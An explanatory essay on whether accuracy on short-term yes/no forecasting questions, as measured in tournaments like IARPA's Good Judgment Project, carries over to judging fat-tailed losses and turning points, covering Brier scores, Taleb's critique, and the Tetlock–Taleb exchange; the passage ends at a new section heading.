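# Binary prediction accuracy versus judgment about tail risks and turning points

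## Binary questions, calibration and how forecasting tournaments work

In a forecasting tournament, people or computer programs assign probabilities to future events, and the organizers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Psychologists and intelligence agencies have run such contests on a large scale since 2011. As a result, some forecasters now have a long record of measured accuracy, which pundits and consultants almost never have.

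Suppose an adviser, human or AI, has done far better than most on several hundred yes-or-no questions that could each be answered within a few months. A government now wants to know how likely a catastrophic pandemic is, or whether AI progress is about to speed up, and must decide how much weight to give the adviser's record. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability and risk, thinks it should count for very little when extreme losses are possible, because the chance of an event is a poor guide to the damage it would do. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the best-known forecasting tournaments, thinks the skill is real and useful, and that preparing for extremes is a separate task that complements it.

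The government is worried about both tail risks and turning points. A tail risk is the chance of a rare outcome so extreme that it could outweigh everything else. A turning point is a moment when a series, such as employment or the test scores of AI systems, changes direction or pace. Either can exist without the other. For example, a mild recession begins with a turning point but ruins few people, and an enormous earthquake can strike a region whose long-run rate of earthquakes has not changed.

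### Scoring a yes/no forecast

A binary question resolves yes or no, and the forecaster answers it with a probability. The question must make clear what counts as a yes. When the organizers of one tournament asked about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, they defined "significant" as at least 20 people infected and five casualties.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the difference, and average over all the questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here are four invented forecasts:

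| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank raise its rate by June? | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Will the president leave office by December? | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Will the ceasefire hold through March? | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Will an AI model pass 90% on a named test by September? | 30% | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |

The average is 0.225, barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. Two misses account for nearly all of it. (Many of the tournament papers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the score on a binary question. The scores below are on the 0 to 1 scale, halved where necessary.)

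The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe. The proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the term p(1 − p), and the squared gap is zero only when q equals p, so reporting p gives the best expected score. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50%, and 0.30 from saying 100%. Absolute error doesn't reward reporting p in this way. The same forecaster would expect an error of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so people in a contest with that rule would learn to exaggerate.

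A good Brier score depends on two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely, and scores 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% on 20 questions, of which 18 resolve yes, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 resolve yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.12, entirely because of discrimination.

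Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used the general version of this arithmetic to take their own results apart:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination (they call it resolution) is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of "yes". Variability equals o(1 − o), where o is that overall frequency, or 0.21 in the example. It depends only on the questions, so forecasters cannot change it. In their illustration, rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable, which is easy to forget when comparing an AI system's score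 on one set with a human's score on another.

### The IARPA tournaments

In an earlier study by Tetlock, published in 2005, 284 experts made about 29,000 political predictions and had trouble outperforming even simple statistical models. But those experts were anonymous and were not competing. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 among five university-based groups. Each group recruited its own forecasters and sent IARPA a daily probability for every open question. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their methods.

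The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. By the end of the second year its lead was so large that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*). Over the four years the project gathered more than a million forecasts on over 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

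Its forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and with or without a training module of about 45 minutes on probabilistic reasoning. Everyone who answered enough questions got the same modest payment regardless of accuracy, and the reward for accuracy was a place on the leader board. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% in five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, and the project selected a new top 2% every year.

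As a group, superforecasters stayed well ahead in the second year, when many would have fallen back to the average if their earlier results had been luck. On questions open for at least a month, they scored 0.125 in the first week, 0.095 in the middle and 0.035 in the last week. Untrained people working alone scored 0.23, 0.195 and 0.13 over the same stages. A superforecaster with months to go was about as accurate as an ordinary volunteer with days to go. Some of this advantage came from effort, since superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in regular teams. Individual membership was less stable than the group's performance. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

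Differences in skill also appeared early. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, ranked forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, when the typical participant had tried about 15. The best 100 and the worst 100 at that point remained more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. A forecaster's record on a few dozen questions therefore helps predict their accuracy on the next few dozen, at least when the questions are similar.

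The best source on the size of superforecasters' individual advantage is *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which analyzed 888,328 forecasts on 380 binary questions. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.093, compared with 0.153 for all forecasters together and 0.189 for untrained individuals. The superforecasters' median across questions was only 0.032, so they were very nearly right on a typical question, and a minority of bad misses made up much of their total error.

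They were also well calibrated, as were most forecasters in the project. Moore and colleagues found overconfidence of about 3% across three years, falling to 1% among forecasters who were both trained and working in teams. Forecasters were less well calibrated when they were certain. When they said 100% during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

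The most impressive headline figures are for pooled forecasts and should not be applied to a single adviser. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project's best algorithm beat the simple average of the control group by 60% and the rival teams by 40%. They attribute roughly 10% each to better recruits, training and teamwork, and another 35% over plain averaging to the method of combining forecasts. That method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 1, on the theory that a crowd jointly knows more than its average reflects. Moving a forecast from 80% to 90% improves its score by 0.03 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.17 if it does not. One expert told Kokotajlo that, judging by later data, the success of this adjustment had been a fluke.

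The claim that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%, made in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), is often repeated, but the evidence supports a narrower one. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, the claim rests on a comparison between a pooled forecast from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters and a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded on the outcomes and the price served as the probability. The pooled forecast was 34.7% more accurate over 139 questions. This is still a striking result for volunteers without access to secrets, but it is evidence about a method of combining people's forecasts. Nobody has data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst.

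### Between 10% and 90%, and soon

The way IARPA chose its tournament questions is central to the dispute with Taleb. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that expert question writers looked for events they judged, in advance, to be between 10% and 90% likely, and that would resolve soon enough to give forecasters quick feedback. Questions that almost nobody can get better at, such as whether the S&P 500 will rise tomorrow, would not help to rank the contestants, and neither would questions that almost everybody gets right, such as whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. This was a sensible way to choose questions for measuring skill, but it excluded, by design, the kind of event that Taleb worries about.

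The limits applied only to the questions, so forecasters could still answer 1% or 99%, and 19% of the estimates that Friedman and colleagues studied were exactly 0% or 100%. When they rounded all of superforecasters' estimates between 0% and 14% to about 7%, the Brier scores became 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median, which is evidence that these forecasters could tell a 1% event from a 7% event. But forecasters often give 1% on a tournament question because the deadline is close. For example, a leader whose fall looked 40% likely in spring, and who is still in office a week before the question closes, will probably survive the week. Judging that correctly is a different task from estimating a 1% or one-in-ten-thousand chance of something that has never happened.

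Events surprised forecasters even on questions inside the range. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone between September and December 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained individuals. Yet for someone who averaged 0.10 on 99 other questions, a score of 0.72 on this one would raise the overall average only to 0.106.

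The questions were also short-term, staying open for a little over three months on average. Friedman and colleagues analyzed forecasts made an average of 76 days before closing, and state that their data cannot describe multiyear forecasts. IARPA kept to short-term questions in its next program, a contest in combining human and machine predictions. Metaculus' *Questions from the IARPA forecasting competition* (2018) introduced the contest to users of that forecasting website. A sample question on HeroX, a platform for prize contests, was how many missile tests North Korea would conduct in August 2019.

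Questions about AI progress suit this format well, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants to build or check an adviser's record. A question about whether some model will reach a given score on a named test by the end of June resolves on a known date, usually from a published number, whereas a question about whether AI will transform the economy by 2040 will not resolve in time to help choose an adviser today. An evaluator can write dozens of these short-term questions a year on the subject the adviser will advise on, and the result from the first 25 tournament questions suggests that differences in skill would start to show quickly. If the adviser is an AI system, it also cannot have seen the answers to new questions in training. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has used short-term questions to assess human forecasters. Its *Assessing Near-Term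 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores a group's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In 2022, the same group had also forecast long-run dangers from AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

It is much less certain that skill on the short questions carries over to the long ones. Kokotajlo, writing with AI forecasts in mind, thought the habits of good tournament forecasters were worth imitating, but pointed out that the evidence came mainly from forecasts of geopolitical events at most a few years away. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that the continued fall in the price of computing hardware would be fairly easy to predict and the appearance of new technologies very difficult. If that guess is right, an adviser could build an excellent record on quarterly AI questions largely by extending trends, and that record would not show whether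 the adviser could tell when a trend was about to break.

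## The probability of an event and the size of the loss

In *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), Taleb describes a meeting at an investment firm where someone asked for a view on the stock market. He answered that it would probably rise a little over the next week, and put the chance at "about 70%" (quoted in Jon's 2012 review). This confused the others, because Taleb had just boasted of a large bet that the market would fall.

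A person can consistently forecast that a market will rise and bet that it will fall, if the possible fall is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. The average change is 0.7 × 1% − 0.3 × 10% = −2.3%. A forecast of a rise will usually be right, but buying because of it will lose money on average.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, builds a general argument on this story. It runs as follows:

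1. People and societies have to care about their exposure, meaning the gain or loss they would bear at each possible size of an outcome. Whether the outcome happens is only part of that.
2. Many of the sizes that matter most, such as deaths in wars or losses in market crashes, have fat tails: extreme values are common enough to dominate the average.
3. When tails are fat, skill at judging the probability that a loss will pass some threshold does not carry over to judging the expected loss.
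4. A good record on binary questions is therefore little evidence that a forecaster can handle tail risk.

Taleb made an earlier version of this case with Tetlock in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They contrasted "binaries", which pay one of two fixed amounts, with "vanilla" exposures (a term from options trading), whose payoff depends on the size of the outcome. They warned that people often replace a difficult question about an exposure with an easier yes/no question. An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* uses the First World War as an example. A few observers saw that Europe's great powers might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill 20 million people. Taleb and Tetlock have since disagreed about whether their paper presents tournaments and the study of tail risk as complementary.

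### Fat tails and expected loss

Death tolls from epidemics are a good example of a fat-tailed distribution. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than about a thousand people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few very large epidemics account for most of the deaths.

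The formal definition of a fat tail uses the exceedance probability P(X > x), the chance that a quantity X is larger than x. In a fat-tailed distribution, this probability falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α) for large x. The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already was. In a normal distribution, each further doubling divides the probability by a larger factor. A value is about 700 times less likely to be more than four standard deviations above the average than more than two, and about 50 billion times less likely to be more than eight above than more than four.

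The tail index also determines which averages exist. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if α is 1 or less, so is the mean. (Cirillo and Taleb work with the reciprocal, ξ = 1/α, so in their paper a higher number means a fatter tail.)

Now let X be a loss and K a threshold. The expected loss above K is the average loss when every loss of K or less counts as zero. It is tempting to estimate it by multiplying the probability of passing K by K itself. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write out what that leaves off:

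expected loss above K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

Each loss X above the threshold K can be split into K and the excess over K. Every such loss includes the full K, so the first part contributes K × P(X > K) to the expected loss. The excess runs from K to X, so it covers a point x above K only if X is greater than x. Averaged over all possible losses, each point x therefore contributes P(X > x), and adding up these contributions gives the integral of P(X > x) from K upward.

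In an invented century of records, floods cost more than $1 billion in five separate years: $1.2 billion, $1.5 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion and $30 billion. Multiplying the 5% annual probability by the $1 billion threshold gives $50 million a year, but these floods cost an average of $377 million a year. Most of the difference comes from the $30 billion flood, and a forecaster could have had the 5% exactly right without knowing a flood could be that large.

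How much the integral adds depends on how quickly the probabilities fall above K. For a power law, P(X > x) = (L/x)^α, where L sets the scale. If α is greater than 1, the integral from K upward is

L^α × K^(1−α) / (α − 1) = K × P(X > K) / (α − 1).

Adding the first term gives an expected loss of K × P(X > K) × α/(α − 1). This is α/(α − 1) times the probability multiplied by the threshold, and the ratio stays the same as the threshold rises. For distributions that only approach a power law at large sizes, the ratio tends to the same number.

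For thin tails the ratio tends to 1. Taleb calculates it for a normal distribution as 1.36 when the threshold has a one-in-ten chance of being passed, 1.14 at one in a hundred, and 1.06 at one in ten thousand. With thin tails, a loss that passes a high threshold usually passes it only just, so the shortcut does little harm. The following values for power laws come from the formula:

| Tail index α | Doubling the threshold divides the probability by | Expected loss divided by (probability × threshold) |
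|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 2.0 | 101 |

The probabilities in the last two rows decline at almost the same rate, so years of data might not distinguish the two cases, but their expected losses differ by a factor of nine.

Taleb's earlier working paper *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* contains a related calculation. When the tail index of a power law falls from about 1.23 to 1.01, the chance of passing a threshold doubles from 2% to 4%, and the expected loss above the threshold grows about 37-fold. A forecaster who stayed at 2% would have a barely worse Brier score, but anyone who had set aside money to cover the old expected loss would have less than 3% of what they needed.

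Taleb uses the ratio to challenge a well-known finding in psychology that people overestimate the chance of rare dangers such as botulism and tornadoes. If the tail index is 1.1, someone who answers 11% when the true probability is 1% overestimates the probability elevenfold, but multiplying their answer by the threshold gives exactly the expected loss. Perhaps the people in those experiments built the severity into their answers, but Taleb reports no experiment that tests this.

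### A correct forecast and a large loss

In February 2018 a sudden jump in volatility wiped out XIV, an exchange-traded note whose value depended on volatility. Taleb's simplified version is a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's market move in standard deviations. The holder gains on quiet days and loses on any day when the market moves by more than 1. The fund forecasts that the average daily move will be below 1. Here are two possible weeks:

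| Daily moves | Average move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | five days at 0, two at +1: total +2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | six days at +1, one at −24: total −18 |

The forecast is correct both times, and in the second week the fund goes bust.

This example is a good warning about choosing the wrong question, but weaker evidence against binary questions in general. The forecast was about the average move, while the contract paid according to the average *squared* move, which was 0.71 in the first week and 3.57 in the second. "Will the average squared move be below 1?" is also a binary question, and for this contract it is the same as asking whether the fund will make money. The right answers would have been yes for the first week and no for the second. However, even this better question does not distinguish between losing 1 and losing 18.

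Taleb's second example is harder to repair by rewording. Take a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and hold the average loss at $100 million while raising σ, the parameter for how uncertain the loss is. The threshold is also $100 million. Taleb's formulas give these results:

| σ | Chance of passing $100 million | Expected loss above $100 million | Average loss, if it passes |
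|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | $60 million | $149 million |
| 1 | 31% | $69 million | $224 million |
| 2 | 16% | $84 million | $530 million |
| 4 | 2% | $98 million | $4.3 billion |

Greater uncertainty makes the event less likely but increases the expected loss. Taleb compares this to venture capital, where a riskier project is less likely to succeed but pays more if it does. A forecaster who correctly cut the probability from 40% to 2% would improve their score, but a reader would be wrong to take the cut as good news.

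Whether the probability and the expected loss move in opposite directions depends on the threshold. At $1 billion, ten times the average loss, raising σ from 1 to 2 increases the chance of passing the threshold from about 0.3% to 1.6%, and the expected loss above it from about $4 million to $44 million. Taleb's working paper has a similar result for a bell curve whose tails get fatter while its variance stays the same. Moderately large moves become less common, but moves of more than about 2.13 standard deviations become more common. So at extreme thresholds, the probability and the expected loss often rise together, although the loss can rise much faster.

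A pattern like the one in the table may be emerging with AI systems that act on their users' behalf. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could cover such systems, finds that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control them. If that warning is right, an adviser who correctly predicted a falling incident rate could still leave an insurer short of capital.

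### Capped losses and human extinction

How much this matters depends on the exposure. Taleb accepts that some exposures are binary, including casino bets, the result of a referendum, and whether a single patient survives a set period. A referendum's effect on the economy, however, is not binary. The working paper goes further and states that binary predictions "tend to work", at least over short periods with rapid feedback. It lists elections and sports as suitable subjects for prediction markets, and revolutions and financial crashes as questionable ones.

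Other exposures vary in size but have a maximum. If losses cannot exceed C, every loss above K is between K and C, so the expected loss above K is between K × P(X > K) and C × P(X > K). Good binary forecasts are therefore very useful to the issuer of a contract that pays out between $1 million and $2 million. The probability of a payout alone determines the issuer's expected loss to within a factor of two, however fat the tail of the underlying damage.

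Caps are common in insurance. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) discusses software companies that accept liability for their AI's mistakes up to a contractual limit. One flaw in a model could trigger claims on every contract at once, but the limits would still cap the company's total bill. Customers or bystanders bear any losses above the limit, so a government considering the same risk faces a larger and more open-ended exposure than the company does.

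The number of people alive also sets a ceiling on deaths, but it is usually far above the threshold. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000, with a world population of 8 billion, C is 40,000 times K, so the ceiling hardly restricts the possible death toll. Taleb treats such variables as if they had no ceiling, which is reasonable when C is that far above K. At a threshold of one billion deaths, though, C is only eight times K.

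With human extinction, the threshold and the maximum loss are the same, because everybody dies. The expected number of deaths from extinction is therefore its probability multiplied by the population, with no range of sizes to integrate over. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb observe that humanity now has the technology to cause a loss of that size through war. Some people would also count the loss of all future generations, which makes the stakes far higher and much more disputed. That disagreement is about how bad extinction would be, and a forecaster's skill at predicting sizes would not settle it.

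The objection about size is therefore weak for extinction, and "Will humans go extinct by 2100?" is a reasonable binary question, at least in form. The remaining difficulty is rarity, because tournament questions do not test whether a forecaster can judge the tiny probability of something that has never happened.

Most of what people call an AI catastrophe falls short of extinction, so the size of the loss still matters. A "catastrophe" could be a week without electricity in one country or a billion deaths. A government learns very little from a 5% estimate unless it knows how large a loss must be to count as a catastrophe. It also needs to know how far losses could exceed that threshold.

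### How fat the tails are

According to Taleb's 2019 paper, researchers since the 1960s have shown that practically all economic variables are fat-tailed or at least belong to an intermediate class that includes the lognormal. Taleb says the same of the sizes of cities and firms, the number of war victims, and damage from earthquakes and hurricanes.

Grouping the intermediate class with the rest makes the claim easier to defend, but weaker. For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of expected loss to probability times threshold tends to 1 as the threshold rises, but very slowly. With σ at 2, the ratio is about 2.1 when the chance of passing the threshold is one in a thousand, and 1.6 when it is one in a million. Ignoring a factor of two is a mistake, but a much smaller one than ignoring a factor of 11. The error from the shortcut therefore depends on which kind of tail a risk has, and there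 are few data for deciding this because extremes are rare.

The epidemic study provides the most striking evidence for very fat tails. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62, so α is about 0.62, well below the value of 1 at which the mean becomes infinite. Since deaths cannot exceed the world's population, they describe the mean as only apparently infinite. They transformed the data to account for this limit, fitted the tail, and converted the result back into deaths. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, they estimated the true average at 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. They conclude that the average for past wars also understates the average to expect, because the record is unlikely to contain the worst that could happen.

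That estimate of the tail index is rough. Its standard error is 0.52, so going two standard errors either side gives values of α from roughly 0.4 to 1.7, some of which imply a finite mean even without a cap. Cirillo and Taleb checked their result by randomly changing each death toll by up to 20%, ten thousand times, and ξ stayed above 1. This is reassuring about errors in old chronicles, but all ten thousand versions contain the same 72 epidemics, so the check can't show whether a different run of history would have given a different index. Taleb is cautious about such estimates in general, and told the interviewer Joseph Walker "I would not get married to these exponents" when Walker brought up well-known ones for things such as city sizes.

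*Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (Corral, 2020) makes the more serious objection that Cirillo and Taleb had to assume how the probabilities drop off as deaths approach the whole population, and that nothing in the data supports their particular curve because no epidemic has come anywhere near that size. Corral kept their tail index and tried other curves. The estimated average toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.6 million to 25.7 million, and Cirillo and Taleb's curve gave the highest figure. Corral also found that their curve concentrates probability close to the death of everyone on Earth, which looks physically unrealistic.

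All of Corral's versions fit the observed epidemics about equally well, so a forecaster could have excellent estimates of the chance of passing 200,000 deaths, and even a million, while the expected toll remained uncertain by a factor of ten. This supports Taleb's point that the probability can't stand in for the expected loss, but it weakens another of his points, because specialists in extremes face the same uncertainty. Corral concludes that calculating such averages is pointless and that people should measure the risk in some other way.

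Losses from new technologies are even harder to estimate, because there may be no record of past disasters. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* notes that nobody has the historical loss data needed to estimate how AI catastrophes cluster, which leaves analogies with cloud outages and attacks on software supply chains. If an adviser on AI quotes a precise expected loss from a catastrophe, the figure depends on which analogy they chose.

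Taleb recommends spending less effort on the estimate and more on the exposure. In the 2019 paper, risk management means changing the size of the loss an outcome would cause. In 2007, the investment bank Morgan Stanley expected a "collapse" in real estate and tried to protect itself. By Taleb's account, it arranged its positions so that they gained from a mild decline and lost from a severe one. The bank was right that a crisis was coming, but it lost $10 billion on the hedge. Knowing the probability of a decline would not have helped. The bank needed to ask how much it would lose in a decline twice as deep, which doesn't require a forecast.

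### Whether skill at one carries over to the other

Taleb proves that the probability of passing a threshold is not a substitute for the expected loss above it. He also shows that a binary bet cannot properly hedge an open-ended exposure, because the bet pays the same amount however large the loss gets. Matching the loss would take an infinite series of bets at higher and higher thresholds.

One bad miss hardly changes a long Brier record, because yes/no results average out quickly. In a thousand tosses of a fair coin, for example, the chance of 750 or more heads is less than one in 10^18. A trader's profits are not stable in this way, and when they have fat tails, one day's result can outweigh those of the rest of a career. The stability of a binary record makes it a fairly reliable measure of accuracy on yes/no questions, but it also means the record can look excellent right up to a disaster,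 and even after one.

In 2023, Taleb and colleagues made the much stronger claim that, because one quantity does not hedge the other, being good at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the expected loss. That does not follow, because a quantity that is useless as a hedge can still help in estimating the loss. For example, the number of buildings that burned in a city last year does not determine the cost of the fires, since one building might have been an oil refinery, but anyone estimating the cost would still want to know the number.

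For a power law with tail index α, expected loss equals threshold × probability × α/(α − 1). If the true probability is 1% and one adviser says 4%, that adviser's expected loss will be four times too high, unless another error cancels it. An adviser who says 1% avoids that mistake, but both advisers may not know the multiplier, α/(α − 1). If the tail index could be anything from 1.1 to 1.5, the multiplier could be anything from 11 to 3, an uncertainty about as large as the first adviser's error. If the index could be as low as 1.01, the multiplier could be 101, and the difference between 1% and 4% would matter little by comparison. Skill at estimating probabilities is therefore less useful as tails get fatter, and less useful still when nobody knows how fat they are, but it keeps some value.

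The reason a probability has changed also matters. If every possible loss doubles and the tail index stays the same, the chance of passing a high threshold and the expected loss above it increase in the same proportion. If the index falls, as in Taleb's working paper, a doubled probability can come with a 37-fold increase in expected loss. If uncertainty grows while the average stays fixed, the probability of passing that average falls as the expected loss rises. The probability alone doesn't show which of these has happened, so a forecaster who explains the change may tell the reader a good deal about the tail, though the explanation doesn't affect the Brier score.

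The 2019 paper goes further and suggests that a binary record is likely to be a "reverse indicator" under some distributions. If so, the record would carry information after all, since one could bet against the people with the best records. This can happen in finance, where a fund that sells insurance against crashes makes money in most months and loses enormously in a few. Anyone who picks funds by how often they win will end up with many of this type. Taleb and colleagues say that the hedge funds with the best records proved the most vulnerable in 2008. But those funds earned their records by taking on tail risk. A well-calibrated tournament forecaster who says 70% takes on no such risk, and ignoring crashes does not improve their score on a question about an election. The finance example is a good reason to distrust a record of frequent profits, but a much weaker reason to think that accurate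 forecasters are worse than other people at judging extremes.

No theorem about probability distributions can show whether people who are good at estimating probabilities are also better at estimating the size of losses. Someone might be good at estimating the chance of a war because they know the history, look for comparable cases and change their mind when the facts change, and these habits could also help them estimate how many people it would kill. But the habits might depend on quick feedback, which extreme events do not provide. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same forecasters to estimate both the probabilities and the sizes of many events, including some very large ones, and check whether those who estimated the probabilities well also estimated the sizes well.

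## The tournament researchers' reply and the critics' rejoinder

The argument between Taleb and Tetlock reached the *International Journal of Forecasting* before anyone had run such a test. Tetlock had told Taleb on Twitter in April 2019 to persuade a good journal to publish a serious critique, and promised to respond. The critique came a year later, as a small part of a dispute about COVID-19.

In March 2020, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions about the pandemic without reliable data. In June, he and two co-authors argued that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020; published in a journal in 2022) that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong. Taleb and his co-authors objected to any forecast of a single death toll, even an accurate one, because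 one number leaves out nearly everything that matters about a fat-tailed quantity.

Part of their case concerns how much data an average needs to be reliable. The average of past cases never converges if the tail index is 1 or less, and converges extremely slowly if it is a little above 1. At about 1.13, the average of 10^14 observations is roughly as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. The paper advises treating anything with an index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, and Cirillo repeats the advice in a section of *Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020), a survey of the field.

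The paper discusses tournaments in only a few lines. Taleb and his co-authors accept that people can forecast exceedance probabilities even when they can't forecast averages, and that the Brier score suits such forecasts. But they call superforecasting a "masquerade", and they say in a footnote that using "sports-like" tournaments to assess tails, instead of extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values), violates elementary probability theory.

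Tetlock and colleagues replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that they had never tried to assess tail risks. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts answer questions that would resolve soon. They compared dismissing the tournaments to dismissing scientists who improve people's eyesight by 30% because nobody can yet see a predator miles away.

The tournament researchers are right about the history, because a contest that left out events thought less than 10% likely was plainly not built to measure tail risks. In their 2023 rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues no longer press the charge about the tournaments' purpose, and say that by "masquerade" they meant confusing a probability with an expected loss. That complaint is fairer, and it could apply to the passage where the researchers ask whether a president would have been more likely to act on warnings of a pandemic in 2019 if the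 officials giving them had had good measured track records. The officials would presumably have earned those records on ordinary questions, and the president would be relying on them for a tail risk.

### Accuracy and the alarm threshold

The main argument in the reply comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study how well people or instruments distinguish a signal from noise. The theory can be applied to a forecaster who assigns a level of concern to each of many possible threats. Real threats cause more concern on average, but some false threats cause more concern than some real ones. The government sounds an alarm whenever the concern passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms.

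A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of real threats caught against the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, with one point for every possible threshold. A more accurate forecaster has a higher curve. In the simplest version, the forecaster's concern is normally distributed for both real threats and harmless cases, and d-prime is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Tetlock and his co-authors drew hypothetical curves with a d-prime of 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for regular forecasters, which they describe as rough approximations of tournament results.

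A government using the superforecasters' curve must accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases to catch half of the real threats. With regular forecasters, it must accept them in 31%. Forecasting research tries to raise the curve, and policymakers choose a point on it. Someone who fears a catastrophe will choose a low threshold and accept many false alarms. On this account, Taleb is arguing about the threshold, which does not conflict with trying to raise the curve.

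How worried a government should be when an alarm sounds depends not only on those percentages but also on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among the cases examined. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 possible threats are real, and that the curves still apply. Of the 100 real threats, each group catches 50. Superforecasters also raise about 1,580 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless cases, so the chance that one of their alarms is real is 50 out of 1,630, or 3.1%. Regular forecasters raise about 3,070 false alarms, so the chance for theirs is 1.6%.

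The same calculation for the other thresholds in the figure gives these results:

| Real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | Chance an alarm is real | False alarms, regular forecasters | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 3.1% | 31% | 1.6% |
| 84% | 50% | 1.7% | 67% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1% | 96% | 1.0% |

In the top row, the better forecasters catch the same number of threats with nearly 1,500 fewer false alarms, which could save a government a great deal of money. In the bottom row, both groups sound the alarm almost all the time, so an alarm barely raises the probability of a threat above the original 1%. Accuracy and caution are separate choices, as the tournament researchers argue, but the forecasters' skill matters less as the policymaker becomes more cautious. A policymaker who insists on missing almost nothing gains little from a d-prime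 of 1.0.

If superforecasters used a stricter threshold, sounding the alarm only when their concern was three standard deviations above the average for harmless cases, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 15%. But they would catch only 2% of the real threats.

### Whether the curves apply to rare events

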